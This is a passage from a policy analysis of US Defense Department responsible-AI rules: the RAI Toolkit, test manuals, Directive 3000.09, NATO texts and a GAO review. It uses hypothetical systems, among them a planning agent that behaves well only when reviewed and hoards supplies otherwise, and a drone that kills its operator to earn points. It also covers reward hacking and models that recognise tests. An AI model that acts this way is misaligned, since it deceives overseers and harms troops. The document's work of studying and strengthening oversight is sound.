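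The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* has about 70 tools, most of them open-source software that anyone can download. The office describes them as illustrations, endorses none of them, and reminds staff to get each one approved in the usual way. It expected to replace many of them with tools that the department would build or buy.

To choose the tools, the designers read each ethical principle phrase by phrase and worked out what kind of tool each phrase would need. They then searched the market and found that no tool existed for some phrases. The CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* gives one example for the governable principle. A team building software that detects and tracks objects can use tools that estimate how uncertain the software is or flag inputs unlike its training data. The CDAO says this addresses "part of" the promise to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The example fits the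 target recognizer almost exactly but hardly applies to the other three systems.

### Who answers, and when

The CDAO states that the toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. Teams can work through all of it, pick out the questions for one stage, or use only the list of tools. The office recommends starting at the beginning of a project and returning to the questions throughout.

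The questions follow a project through seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. For each item, the designers assigned people to five roles. One person does the work, another is accountable and gives final approval, and others support the work, advise on it, or receive the result. For example, a data scientist might do the work on a question about how people labeled a set of pictures, and the program manager might approve it. Users can filter the questions by job, so the program manager doesn't need to know everything or search for the right expert.

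This division of labor assumes a large program. The CDAO also offers the toolkit to "teams of one", who build a tool for their own office. In that case, the same person does the work and approves it.

The designers marked some questions as "gates", which a team should deal with before moving to the next stage. A short version of the toolkit contains only these questions. But the office describes the gates as recommendations, and each project decides what counts as passing, on the grounds that its staff understand their own field best. In 2023 the office was still planning a tool to make clear who is accountable for setting a gate and for going through it.

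### The six SHIELD steps

The assessment's name, SHIELD, is an acronym of its six steps. The target recognizer makes a good example for following them.

In the first step, Set Foundations, the team collects the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply to the project and looks for risks and opportunities. The CDAO wants the team to look well beyond the operation itself, at effects on society, the environment, and political and economic structures. The team condenses its findings into "Statements of Concern", short factual statements that it updates throughout the project. For the recognizer, one statement might be that it could misidentify vehicles in weather that its training pictures don't show.

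The team then turns each concern into something it can measure, in the step called Hone Operationalizations. The CDAO asks for a way to assess every requirement and concern, with benchmarks for success and failure. The team also has to consider which errors matter more. The recognizer could mistake a truck for a missile launcher, and someone may attack the truck, or it could mistake a launcher for a truck, and the launcher may shoot down an aircraft. The team also examines where the data came from and whether the task needs AI.

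Improve & Innovate covers development or purchase. The recognizer's developers could add pictures of snow and install a check for unfamiliar inputs. If a vendor is building the recognizer, the CDAO wants both sides to agree in advance who is accountable when something goes wrong. It also asks whether they have budgeted for eleven activities, including monitoring, routine audits and the system's retirement, which a program can't pay for if it has spent all its money on development.

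In the Evaluate step, the team compares results with the benchmarks it set. Some of this evaluation happens during integration and deployment, when the CDAO asks whether anyone has tested the system in its operational context and on the hardware troops will use, and whether user training has worked.

In Log for Traceability, the step named after the traceable principle, the team checks that its documents are in order and sets up ways to report incidents, find the root causes of failures, and audit the system, its components and its operators. The CDAO also asks what protections whistleblowers have and how people harmed by the system can seek redress, which would matter to officers whom the promotion model has marked down. The traceable principle affects earlier steps too. During assessment the team records how it cleaned and changed its data, and during development it plans a matrix that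 links each version of the model to its test results.

The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* covers most of the governable principle in its last step, Detect via Continuous Monitoring. It directs teams to set up procedures for monitoring the system and to confirm that these can detect and avoid unintended consequences. Teams should also have procedures through which systems showing unintended behavior can be "disengaged, deactivated, or rolled back".

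The principle does not mention rolling back, which means returning to an earlier version. The addition is useful because it gives staff one less reason to hesitate before switching a system off. If an update made the recognizer worse, the analysts could restore last month's version and keep working. Rolling back might not help with the planning agent, because its fault was there from the start and every earlier version that staff had approved might have it too.

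In the monitoring step, teams also watch for "deskilling", the loss of skills that users no longer practice. Deskilling would make a headquarters reluctant to switch off its planning software after three years of use. The CDAO also asks teams to write a retirement plan that names conditions under which the system will be withdrawn automatically, and to report near misses to a repository so that other projects can learn from them.

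### Ranking risks with DAGR

Teams can use the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), the basis for SHIELD, to find and compare risks. Johnson and Hanna (2024) describe DAGR's parts in their slides, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*. Matthew Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect and the acting head of Responsible AI at the time, and Michael Hanna was a naval intelligence officer.

DAGR sorts risks in two ways. One list covers social, technological, operational, political, economic, and sustainability sources of risk around a system. The other is a hierarchy that covers the data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources, and model operations of the system and the organization running it. The guide treats risks as connected and changing, so reducing one may increase another. For example, collecting more personnel records to correct the promotion model's bias would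 put more private information at risk.

None of the twelve headings refers to a system's objective. A team already worried about a bad scoring rule could list it under "technological" or "model operations", but neither heading would prompt a team to look for one.

Johnson and Hanna define risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, which teams can judge in words or in numbers. A common way to do it in numbers is to rate both from 1 to 5 and multiply. Suppose an official compares three projects this way:

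| Concern | Likelihood | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target recognizer misreads vehicles in snow | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| The promotion model marks down one group of officers | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The planning agent plans well only under review | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The planning agent comes last because the official has seen no sign of trouble and rates the likelihood at 1. But its trials would have looked the same whether or not it had a problem, so they are not evidence that the likelihood is low. The ranking therefore depends on how the official rates an unknown likelihood. If the official rated it at 3 instead, the agent would score 15 and overtake the promotion model.

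When AI systems feed one another, risk also depends on how heavily one relies on another. A simple way to estimate this is to multiply each source's error rate by its share of the inputs. Suppose the planning agent gets 80% of its demand figures from a program that is wrong 5% of the time, and 20% from one that is wrong 15% of the time. The first program accounts for errors in 4% of the figures and the second for errors in 3%. The more accurate program is therefore the larger source of risk, and improving it might be the better use of money.

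The CDAO intended to develop DAGR further, with NIST, into a full risk management framework for military AI during 2024.

### Which faults the questions would expose

The toolkit's assessment, development, deployment and use stages contain 58 numbered items, many with several sub-questions. About ten deal mainly with errors, failures or changed conditions, and five deal with bias in data, labels or results. None of the 58 mentions a system's objective or reward. In the toolkit, the CDAO uses "alignment" to mean a project's consistency with the ethical principles, whereas AI researchers usually use it to mean a system's consistency with what people want from it.

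The table shows which questions would help most with each example system, in paraphrase.

| Example system | Most useful questions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognizer | Does the data represent the conditions of use? How will the team detect errors? | The team notices that it has no pictures of snow |
| Promotion model | Could human bias have affected the labels? How do error rates differ between groups? | The team notices that old panel decisions served as the correct answers |
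| Drone in Colonel Hamilton's story | What failures does the team anticipate? Is anything important hard to measure? | The team finds the flaw only if someone examines what earns points |
| Planning agent | Could feedback used in training have the same problems as labels? | The team notices that reviewers scored every schedule, and may see no problem in that |

The toolkit is strongest on bias. The CDAO asks teams which groups their data might underrepresent, whether the people who labeled it were biased, and whether it reflects the prejudices of the institution that collected it. Teams must also decide which definition of fairness suits the project. A team that answered these questions honestly about the promotion model would find its fault before training it.

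The closest question on badly chosen objectives is whether there are "latent constructs" that will be difficult to measure. A latent construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as merit in an officer, so developers have to use a stand-in. The CDAO then asks whether the difficulty affects the team's estimates of risk, which treats a poor stand-in as a source of imprecision. In Hamilton's story, though, the stand-in is a count of destroyed targets, and the danger is that the drone becomes very good at raising that count. A more pointed question would be how the system could score well while failing its users.

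The toolkit addresses the gaming of metrics only indirectly, in a question about whether metrics will need to change as the system's behavior changes during use. In the use stage, the CDAO also tells teams to ensure that the task specification "remains valid". This would help if the mission changed, but the wording implies that the specification was right to begin with.

None of the 58 items addresses systems that behave differently when people test or watch them. Operational testing helps a little because it uses real hardware and real users, which leaves fewer differences from normal use for a system to respond to. But it still involves evaluators, and the planning agent responds to signs of a reviewer.

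The monitoring items require teams to confirm that unintended consequences can be detected "through these procedures", which cover drift, changes in operational context, the decline of human skills, error, and misuse. The planning agent does not drift, nobody misuses it, and its orders are not errors in any obvious sense. That leaves changes in context. A team that counted the end of human review as a change of context would know to check the agent closely at that point, but most teams would probably think of terrain, weather or a new enemy. The office's summary of the monitoring step refers to "degradation in performance", which the agent's excellent forecasts would not show.

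Two items deal directly with stopping a system, one during assessment and one during use. Both concern whether a process exists, so a team could satisfy them with a document that says whom to call, without ever testing the process. Neither covers who has the authority to stop the system or how long that would take, and the possibility that a system might interfere with its own shutdown does not come up.

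The toolkit handles a concern much better when somebody writes it down. Suppose a logistics officer on the planning agent's team has read about AI models that recognize when they are being tested, and adds a Statement of Concern: "The agent may plan well only when staff review its schedules." In the Hone step, the team would need a way to assess this, and might compare shortages in weeks with and without review. It could count the agent as failing if the shortage rate were twice as high without review. In the Improve step, it could arrange random checks that the agent can't predict. After deployment, the team would track the shortages. If 2% of units ran short in reviewed weeks and 6% in the others, the agent would have failed, but the team would learn this only after some units had already gone without supplies.

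The six steps can therefore handle a concealed objective once someone suspects it, but the team has to imagine the concern first. The CDAO suggests that teams use the toolkit for wargaming, which would help with drones like Hamilton's, since his story was a thought experiment about what such a drone might do.

### General-purpose models and agents

The assessment questions fit a system built for one job. Teams have to state "the specific task that the system performs" and the inputs and outputs it needs. The supplier of a language model that both drafts letters and writes software can't give a useful answer. A team could assess each use separately, but users find new ones faster than it could assess them. The CDAO does, however, ask teams to monitor for novel uses and to plan for updating their assessments when a system gains new functions.

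In one item that already applies to language models, the CDAO asks whether human feedback, the ratings developers use to adjust these models, might have the same problems as other data, such as labels distorted by human bias. That is a good question, but even an unbiased rater can reward a schedule that only looks right.

The questions are less useful for agents. Apart from an item on security approvals, none of the 58 questions covers which other systems the software can reach, and none covers which actions it may take without a person's approval. Those were the weak points when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026.

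The designers knew the standard version would not be enough. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna listed among their next steps versions for generative AI and large language models, for buyers, and for reviews of autonomous weapons. The CDAO released a separate toolkit for generative AI in December 2024.

### Self-assessment and its limits

The toolkit's designers were reacting to assessment processes that they thought could overwhelm a small team and assumed everyone was already an expert. Johnson and Hanna wanted something a small team could finish and learn the subject from. They also argued that it would speed up AI adoption, because commanders use tools they have reason to trust. The department uses AI for everything from equipment repair to targeting, so a single checklist with fixed pass marks would be too strict for some projects and too lax for others.

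The Responsible AI Toolkit is right that it helps to find problems early. Before training, a team can correct the promotion model's labels by spending a few weeks on better data. After two promotion rounds, it would also have to deal with the officers who lost out. A busy team could plausibly forget many of the toolkit's questions, such as who will pay for monitoring in the third year.

But the people who answer the questions usually want the project to succeed, and they set their own pass marks. A team that planned for 95% accuracy and measured 91% could decide that 90% was enough. It might be right, but it doesn't need anyone outside the team to agree. Because the team can change the pass mark or ignore it, the pass mark cannot stop a project.

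The CDAO answers part of this by pointing to reviews that do have authority, such as legal reviews and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. The toolkit produces documents for those reviews, and the office says it helps teams defend their design decisions in them. This division of labor is reasonable as long as the reviewers look beyond those documents. If they start from the team's own Statements of Concern, they will tend to check how well the team handled the risks it identified, and may also miss risks that nobody on the team thought of.

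The incident repository could help teams consider a wider range of risks. If someone reported that agents had tried to alter the record of their work to fool an automatic scorer, the next team to build an agent might add that to its concerns. The CDAO also accepts reports of near misses, which are more common than accidents. The repository's usefulness depends on teams reporting their own embarrassing incidents where others in the department can read about them.

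Johnson and Hanna also wanted to measure how Responsible AI affects mission success. That would be the best evidence for or against the toolkit, but it is hard to collect while use of the toolkit is voluntary. Careful teams are more likely to volunteer, so their projects would probably do better than others even if the toolkit had no effect. To separate the toolkit's effect from the teams' carefulness, the department could require the toolkit for a random half of new projects and compare the results.

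### The toolkit in 2026

The toolkit was still available in February 2026. The CDAO offered it as a "self-evaluation resource" under the name Department of War, which the Trump administration has used for the Defense Department since September 2025. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a guide for organizations in the department, included a question about whether they were using the toolkit effectively.

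The name change shows that someone edited the page after September 2025, but the questions may not have been revised. More than two years after the release, the CDAO still called the toolkit a minimum viable product and promised continuous updates. The office listed versions for two levels of network security, neither of which covers classified information. In 2024 Johnson and Hanna had planned versions for classified networks, where teams working on the most sensitive weapons and intelligence systems would need them.

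## What the test guidance and the autonomous weapons directive require

The Responsible AI Toolkit is optional, but a system that the department buys through its formal process must go through test and evaluation. Developmental testers examine the system while engineers are still building it. Operational testers then have troops use it under realistic conditions.

### Manuals, guidebooks and their gaps

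The department sets requirements for testers in manuals and offers advice on how to meet them in guidebooks, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), an information center the department sponsors. The binding rules for AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which covers operational testing and took effect on 9 December 2024. Much of the advice on earlier testing is in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, February 2025). That guidebook was still on the list of test documents in the *DT&E of Software Guidebook* (Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering) after the department was renamed. The department added a companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025), in September 2025.

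In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), an information sheet for testers, the CDAO warned that there would be no "magic" numbers for responsible AI. It told programs to build an assurance case, an organized argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is good enough for its intended use. The CDAO's later test frameworks cover the model on its own, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and the whole system on a realistic mission.

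These documents don't cover the same systems. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes business systems and decision aids that do not physically act. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. The table applies these limits to the four example systems, assuming the Department of Defense buys each through its formal process.

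| Example system | Operational test manual (binding) | AI guidebook (advice) | Autonomous systems guidebook (advice) | Directive 3000.09 (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognizer | Yes | Yes | No, it only labels pictures for analysts | No |
| Promotion model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone in Colonel Hamilton's story | No, it learned by reinforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning agent | No, it learned by reinforcement | Yes | No, it does not physically act | No |

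The manual therefore covers the recognizer and the promotion model, whose faults testers can find with ordinary methods, and omits the two systems with the wrong goal. Only advice applies to the planning agent. The department had a reason for the exclusion, since a binding procedure is of little use if nobody knows how to carry it out. But by February 2026 the department was already using agentic software, which usually runs on language models, a form of generative AI.

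### What operational testers have to check

Under the manual, operational testers evaluate a system against all five ethical principles, and a program's test strategy must document how the system meets them. For details, the Department of Defense refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit. The toolkit's voluntary questions are therefore the reference for a mandatory evaluation, although none of its 58 main items addresses a system's objective.

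The manual covers unintended behavior in more detail. Testers have to consider how often the system performs unintended tasks and whether users can predict its actions, including outside the conditions it was built for. They also have to evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm. For the recognizer, a tester could slip 50 wrong labels into an exercise and count how many the analysts catch before anyone acts on them. An off switch depends on the people and procedures around the system as well as the software, and this exercise would test both.

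After fielding, testers must support monitoring through measures such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or a "safer mode" when performance becomes a problem. The program manager must plan for this in advance and set the criteria that will trigger new tests. In its framework, the CDAO similarly recommends fielding systems in phases and agreeing on performance thresholds at which people will step in. Someone still has to choose those thresholds, and the planning agent would never trip one based on forecast accuracy.

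The documentation rules are stricter than those in the department's later contract templates. Test strategies must include model cards and data cards, which are similar to datasheets. The program manager has to give testers access to training data and technical specifications. Testers also help shape contracts so that they can examine the vendor's training methods and the model itself, including its trained parameters. The vendor still has to agree to this access, but an auditor who had it would be in a similar position to the three teams that found the planted objective in Anthropic's experiment.

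Testers also keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, so developers can't train a model on the answers. The system could still recognize that it is being tested.

The CDAO's framework on human users comes close to addressing objectives in its requirement that testers assess whether any actions a system takes match the operator's intent. The framework also recommends testing with ordinary troops instead of engineers or a hand-picked "golden" crew. For emergent behavior, which arises when parts of a system interact in ways nobody planned, the CDAO recommends unscripted exercises but concedes that there is no ready-made way to measure such behavior.

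### Testing for gamed scores

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook turns the governable principle into tasks for developmental testers. They should find ways to diagnose undesired behavior, estimate a system's potential for it, evaluate how well people and the system work together, and assess the means of stopping the system. Estimating the potential for undesired behavior matters because the principle's clause on stopping systems covers only deployed systems that have already misbehaved. The guidebook also describes the behavior as "unintended and undesirable", which excludes harmless or welcome surprises.

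Unlike the toolkit, the guidebook tells testers to look for a wrong objective. For systems that learn by reinforcement, the department calls detecting and diagnosing reward hacking a "key" function of developmental testing. It defines reward hacking as exploiting an imperfection in the training setup to earn high rewards with behavior that is ineffective in real operations. It compares this to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. When testers help validate a model, they are also supposed to check that its reward function matches the mission's priorities.

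One example in the guidebook is a chemical weapons detector. If the developers, or the contractor's payments, reward only the detection of attacks, training will penalize missed attacks heavily and false alarms hardly at all. Suppose the detector analyzes 100 air samples a day. A version that catches 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 5% of clean samples would send troops for their gas masks about five times a day, and they would soon ignore it. A version that catches 97% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one clean sample in 10,000 would do so about once every 100 days, and a commander would probably prefer it. Developers can't settle that choice by themselves, so the department wants testers to know what the developers are maximizing and to warn the program manager about any mismatch.

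A tester who followed this advice would have a good chance of catching the flaw in Hamilton's drone, because it is visible in the scoring rule. The planning agent also fits the department's definition, since it earned high rewards and then failed in use. Its flaw would be harder to catch, because approval by experienced logistics staff looks like a sound reward and the bad results appear only outside the trials. The guidebook's short passage on reward hacking recommends early testing but gives no procedure. The department has promised a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning in a later release.

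The guidebook also suggests training several experimental versions of a model with different penalties for each kind of error, to see what trade-offs are available. To investigate a system's objective, testers would instead have to vary what the finished system could gain by misbehaving and see whether its behavior changes in response.

The department also wants evidence of how a model makes decisions. A model might pass a small number of tests by luck, so testers need to know that it decides "for the right reasons". The guidebook describes some tools that measure which parts of an input affect the output most, for example by removing one item at a time and retraining the model. Others record a system's inputs, outputs and sometimes its internal activity. The department wants these tools mainly to predict how a model will behave in new conditions, but acknowledges that people can't interpret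 the inner workings of many modern models.

Metamorphic testing, a method from ordinary software testing, could work on the planning agent. It lets testers check a system without knowing the right answer, as long as they know that a certain change to the input should make no difference. Testers could give the agent 500 supply problems twice, once with a note that staff will review the schedule and once without it. A sound planner would produce much the same schedules both times. If the agent held 12% more stock in the depots when the note was missing, the testers would have found the hoarding before any unit ran short.

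But the testers would have to guess what the agent treats as a sign that it is under review. If it responds to the trial network's address, which is the same in all 1,000 runs, the schedules will match and the testers will learn nothing.

For systems that testers can't fully trust, the department describes runtime assurance. Engineers pair the learned model with a simpler, more dependable one, and a monitor switches between them as the system runs. The monitor might switch if the system enters a state that was rare during training, if an input or output is outside the familiar range, or if a tiny change in the input would alter the output. The planning agent's orders would be within the familiar range, so only the first check might help, and only if the engineers counted the absence of a reviewer as a rare state. Testers also have more to examine, because the monitor, the backup model and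 the switching mechanism can each fail.

### Human judgment and stopping an engagement

Directive 3000.09 has the most detailed requirements for weapons. The department reissued it in January 2023, repeating the five ethical principles and applying them to AI in weapons. Under the directive, autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" about force, AP reported, citing the Congressional Research Service. A person does not have to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it, and it allows such weapons, subject to review. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it fits Hamilton's drone, which may fire unless told not to.

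Such a weapon normally goes through two reviews. According to the AI guidebook, a panel must verify before formal development that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intent. If it can't, it must get further orders or stop. The panel also checks that the program has plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, with more demanding tests where an unintended engagement would do more damage.

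A second review, before fielding, checks whether those tests were adequate. The program must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in operations.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Like the governable principle, this definition depends on what people intended, regardless of the cause. A drone that killed its operator or destroyed its communications tower would meet the definition. The rule on stopping would help less, because the drone could finish its attack on the tower well within the commander's time limit.

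Reprogramming might not help much either. In Hamilton's story, the trainers correct the drone after it kills the operator, and it finds another way around the refusals. A fast correction is safe only if testers then look for what the drone will do instead, which may take longer than the reprogramming.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, AP reported. He also told the department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it. The department would then have to update the test guidance, which cites the 2023 text, to match the new version. Respect for the chain of command is a sensible requirement for Hamilton's drone, but the planning agent would meet it because it never disobeys an order.

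### What a clean test record proves

Reviewers who rely on test results often see a record without failures. If a system completes 300 trials without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A system with a 1% failure rate would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of producing such a record. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of this limit, so 3,000 clean trials would lower it to about 0.1%.

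Even that limit may be too high for a system in heavy use. A planner that issues 10,000 orders a year with a failure rate just under 1% could get almost 100 of them wrong. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, so repeating one scenario 300 times isn't equivalent to testing 300 different scenarios.

The target recognizer breaks the second condition, but testers can fix this. Suppose it gets 300 clear-weather pictures right, but 10% of the pictures in use show snow, and it misreads half of those. Its failure rate in use would be 5%, five times the supposed limit. If the testers instead drew 300 pictures at random from use, the recognizer would have about a 2 in 10 million chance of getting them all right. The manual addresses this by requiring test data that represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples.

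The planning agent breaks the condition differently, because the trial itself changes its behavior. Its trials say nothing about what it does when nobody reviews its orders:

| Clean trials, all under review | Highest plausible failure rate under review | Highest plausible failure rate without review |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

In the manual, the department tells testers to automate tests as much as possible. Automation could make 30,000 trials affordable, but the last column would still be 100%.

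More trials help if the system mistakes some of them for ordinary use. If it fails to recognize 2% of trials, then 300 trials include only about six that show how it behaves unobserved. Even if it passes all six, a failure rate of up to 39% remains plausible. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 15,000 trials. Testers don't know the actual percentage, though, and if the system became better at recognizing tests, the same clean record would be weaker evidence.

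Phased fielding could test the agent in actual use. The department could let the agent plan for one district without any review for two months, and compare its forecasts with reports from the units there. That would probably expose the hoarding, and the resulting shortages would affect one district instead of a whole region. It wouldn't work for an agent whose behavior depended on something other than whether its plans were reviewed, such as how many districts it controlled.

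### Defense safety engineering and the companies' thresholds

The dispute over which safety standard should apply to military AI is partly about this weakness in testing. The AI guidebook refers testers to Military Standard 882E, "System Safety", for the department's general approach to safety. Under the standard, engineers list the ways a system could injure people or destroy equipment, and rate each hazard by severity and probability. They then reduce the risks, preferably by changing the design, with warnings and training as weaker options. An official must formally accept any remaining risk, and greater risks require a more senior official.

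Leading AI companies have written their own safety frameworks. These mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and commit the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. The company usually judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can rewrite the framework.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies were replacing established safety methods with vaguer and weaker ones. They said language models in military use should have to meet the same established standards as any other safety-critical system. In the military standard's example scale, the rarest hazards have a probability below one in a million. Showing by testing alone that a hazard is this rare would take about three million trials without a failure, or nearly six years at one trial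 a minute. A developer who can't show it by other means has to limit what the system can do or ask an official to accept a higher risk.

This approach can protect people even from a system whose objective nobody understands, because engineers can start from the harm they want to prevent. For the planning agent, they would list "a unit runs out of ammunition" as a hazard. They might then set a minimum delivery to each unit, have units report their stocks directly, and require a person to approve any order that holds supplies back. Engineers could take these measures without suspecting that the agent behaves differently under review.

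Others want the department's rules to be more flexible. CNAS (2025) recommended broadening the department's test safety policies to reflect the particular risks of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which would make testing more efficient. It argued that the failure of an uncrewed platform poses a different risk to human life than the failure of a crewed one. This argument is stronger for a drone over an empty test range than for one over a town, where a crash could endanger people on the ground.

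The case against simply adopting the military standard is that safety engineers developed these methods for failures that don't depend on whether anyone is watching. A worn bearing fails at the same rate on a test bench as in an aircraft under the same load, so engineers can apply the measured rate to the aircraft. They can also make a system safer by duplicating parts. If two valves fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together about once in a million. But two copies of the planning agent would hold back the same stock for the same reason, so the second would add almost no protection.

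Defense testers have experience with enemies who hide their methods when observed and adapt to countermeasures. The directive's reviewers expect weapons tests to include enemy interference. But in such tests the adversary is outside the system, and the testers assume that the weapon itself doesn't distinguish a test from a battle and behave differently.

The companies' thresholds have the same problem. They let a company ask how much damage a model could do without first estimating how often it will misbehave, but the company measures capabilities with tests, and a model that recognized the tests could perform below its ability. The military standard, which requires somebody outside the developer to accept the risk, is therefore the better starting point for military systems, so long as officials don't treat a clean record as proof that failures are unlikely when the system could have recognized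 the trials.

The standard already contains part of the remedy. It warns that engineers can't judge software risk by severity and probability alone, because the probability of a software failure is hard to determine. Engineers also grade software by how much control it has over hazardous functions, and more control requires more thorough analysis and testing. Removing the planning agent's authority to issue orders would lower its grade. If the department let the agent keep that authority, it would need more testing, but it would pass those tests too unless somebody changed the conditions of the trials.

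## How far the principles bind the department and are followed

Changing the conditions of a trial takes time and money, and a program that is already late may try to avoid it. How easily it can do so depends on which document calls for the work, and few of the documents that cover the governable and traceable principles can be used to delay a program.

### What happens if a program ignores them

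Secretary Esper adopted the principles in a memorandum, an order from the head of the department to his own staff. The staff are supposed to obey it, but it sets no penalty, and no official has to check a system against it before work can continue. A later secretary could withdraw it with another memorandum. The six tenets of 2021 have much the same standing. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, described the 2021 document as "a memo" and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She added that the department had signaled that staff should implement the tenets.

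Directives, instructions and manuals are the department's standing rules. Offices across the department review a draft before a senior official signs it, and the rule stays in force until someone formally changes or cancels it.

| Document | What it is | If a program ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Memoranda from the department's top two officials | A superior can order the staff to comply, but nothing happens automatically |
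| Responsible AI Pathway (2022) | A plan that gives tasks to offices | The task stays on the list of unfinished work |
| Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | A voluntary aid | Nothing |
| Operational test manual (2024) | Binding rules for testers | The test strategy is incomplete, and officials can refuse to approve it |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding policy for weapons | The weapon lacks the approvals it needs for formal development and fielding |
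| AI strategy (January 2026) | A memorandum from the secretary | An office misses one of the secretary's deadlines |

The principles carry more authority when a stronger document refers to them. Operational testers must evaluate a system against all five, so developers who had ignored the equitable principle would have trouble when the promotion model was tested. The planning agent would not be tested this way, because neither the manual nor the directive covers it. The principles apply to that agent only through a memorandum and a voluntary toolkit.

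People outside the department generally can't sue over a breach of internal policy like this. An officer who got a lower score from the promotion model would have to base a case on some other law or the Constitution.

The deputy secretary can waive the directive's reviews, except the legal one, when there is an urgent military need. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy allows much broader exceptions. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "any non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department wrote the five principles itself, so on a literal reading the board could waive them, along with the test manual and perhaps the directive, but not the law of war or an act of Congress.

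### NATO's version and the Political Declaration

Other governments have agreed to similar texts. NATO's defense ministers endorsed six principles for military AI in October 2021, including one on "governability". In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the declaration that November, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Neither text is legally binding. NATO has a review board that helps its members apply the principles, but the board can't halt a national program.

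| | American text, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Political Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and avoiding unintended consequences | Required | Required | An example of a safeguard |
| Stopping a system that shows unintended behavior | The department keeps the ability to disengage or deactivate it | Users can take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating it | States can respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating it |
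| Purpose of the safeguards | To deal with unintended consequences and behavior | The same, with appropriate interaction between people and machines | To reduce the risk of failures |
| Strength | "Will" | "Will" | "Should" |

NATO's looser wording is more practical because suspending the target recognizer whenever it snows would satisfy it directly, and that is better than switching the recognizer off altogether. NATO's phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" is also closer to what Danny Hillis wanted from the Defense Innovation Board, though "appropriate" leaves each country to decide how much control a person needs.

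The Declaration's first version followed the American text closely and said that states should engineer military AI so that people could stop it. The revised version presents this ability as one possible safeguard against failures. The change makes no difference for the recognizer, which fails at its job. But the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story destroys the missile sites it was built to destroy, so a government that wanted to avoid the commitment could argue that the drone had not failed. That argument would be weak, since a drone that kills its operator has failed by any ordinary standard, but it would be even harder to make under the American text, where the only test is whether anyone intended the behavior.

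The traceable principle has kept more of its meaning. Under the Declaration, methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to the relevant defense personnel and auditable by them, which is close to the wording Esper adopted.

### GAO's review of ten AI uses

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for GAO's review in its report on the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill. GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components about one AI use each. They were the five military services under the department, the Special Operations and Cyber Commands, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO's summaries of the cases are current to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*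 (2026).

GAO warns that the ten cases don't show how common its findings are among the 378 reported uses, a total that CDAO officials thought was probably too low. Even if GAO had chosen the ten cases at random, an answer that three of the ten respondents gave would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%.

All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to this use. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

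The answers about particular systems were less reassuring. Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, so a few of the "don't know" answers may reflect unfinished plans. But a program has to arrange the money and sensors for monitoring early, and Hicks had called for real-time monitoring four years before the survey. A "yes" also does not show what people would monitor, and checking only the planning agent's forecasts would miss the hoarding.

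Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not. Those four offices may not have looked yet, since almost any AI system carries some risk in an operation.

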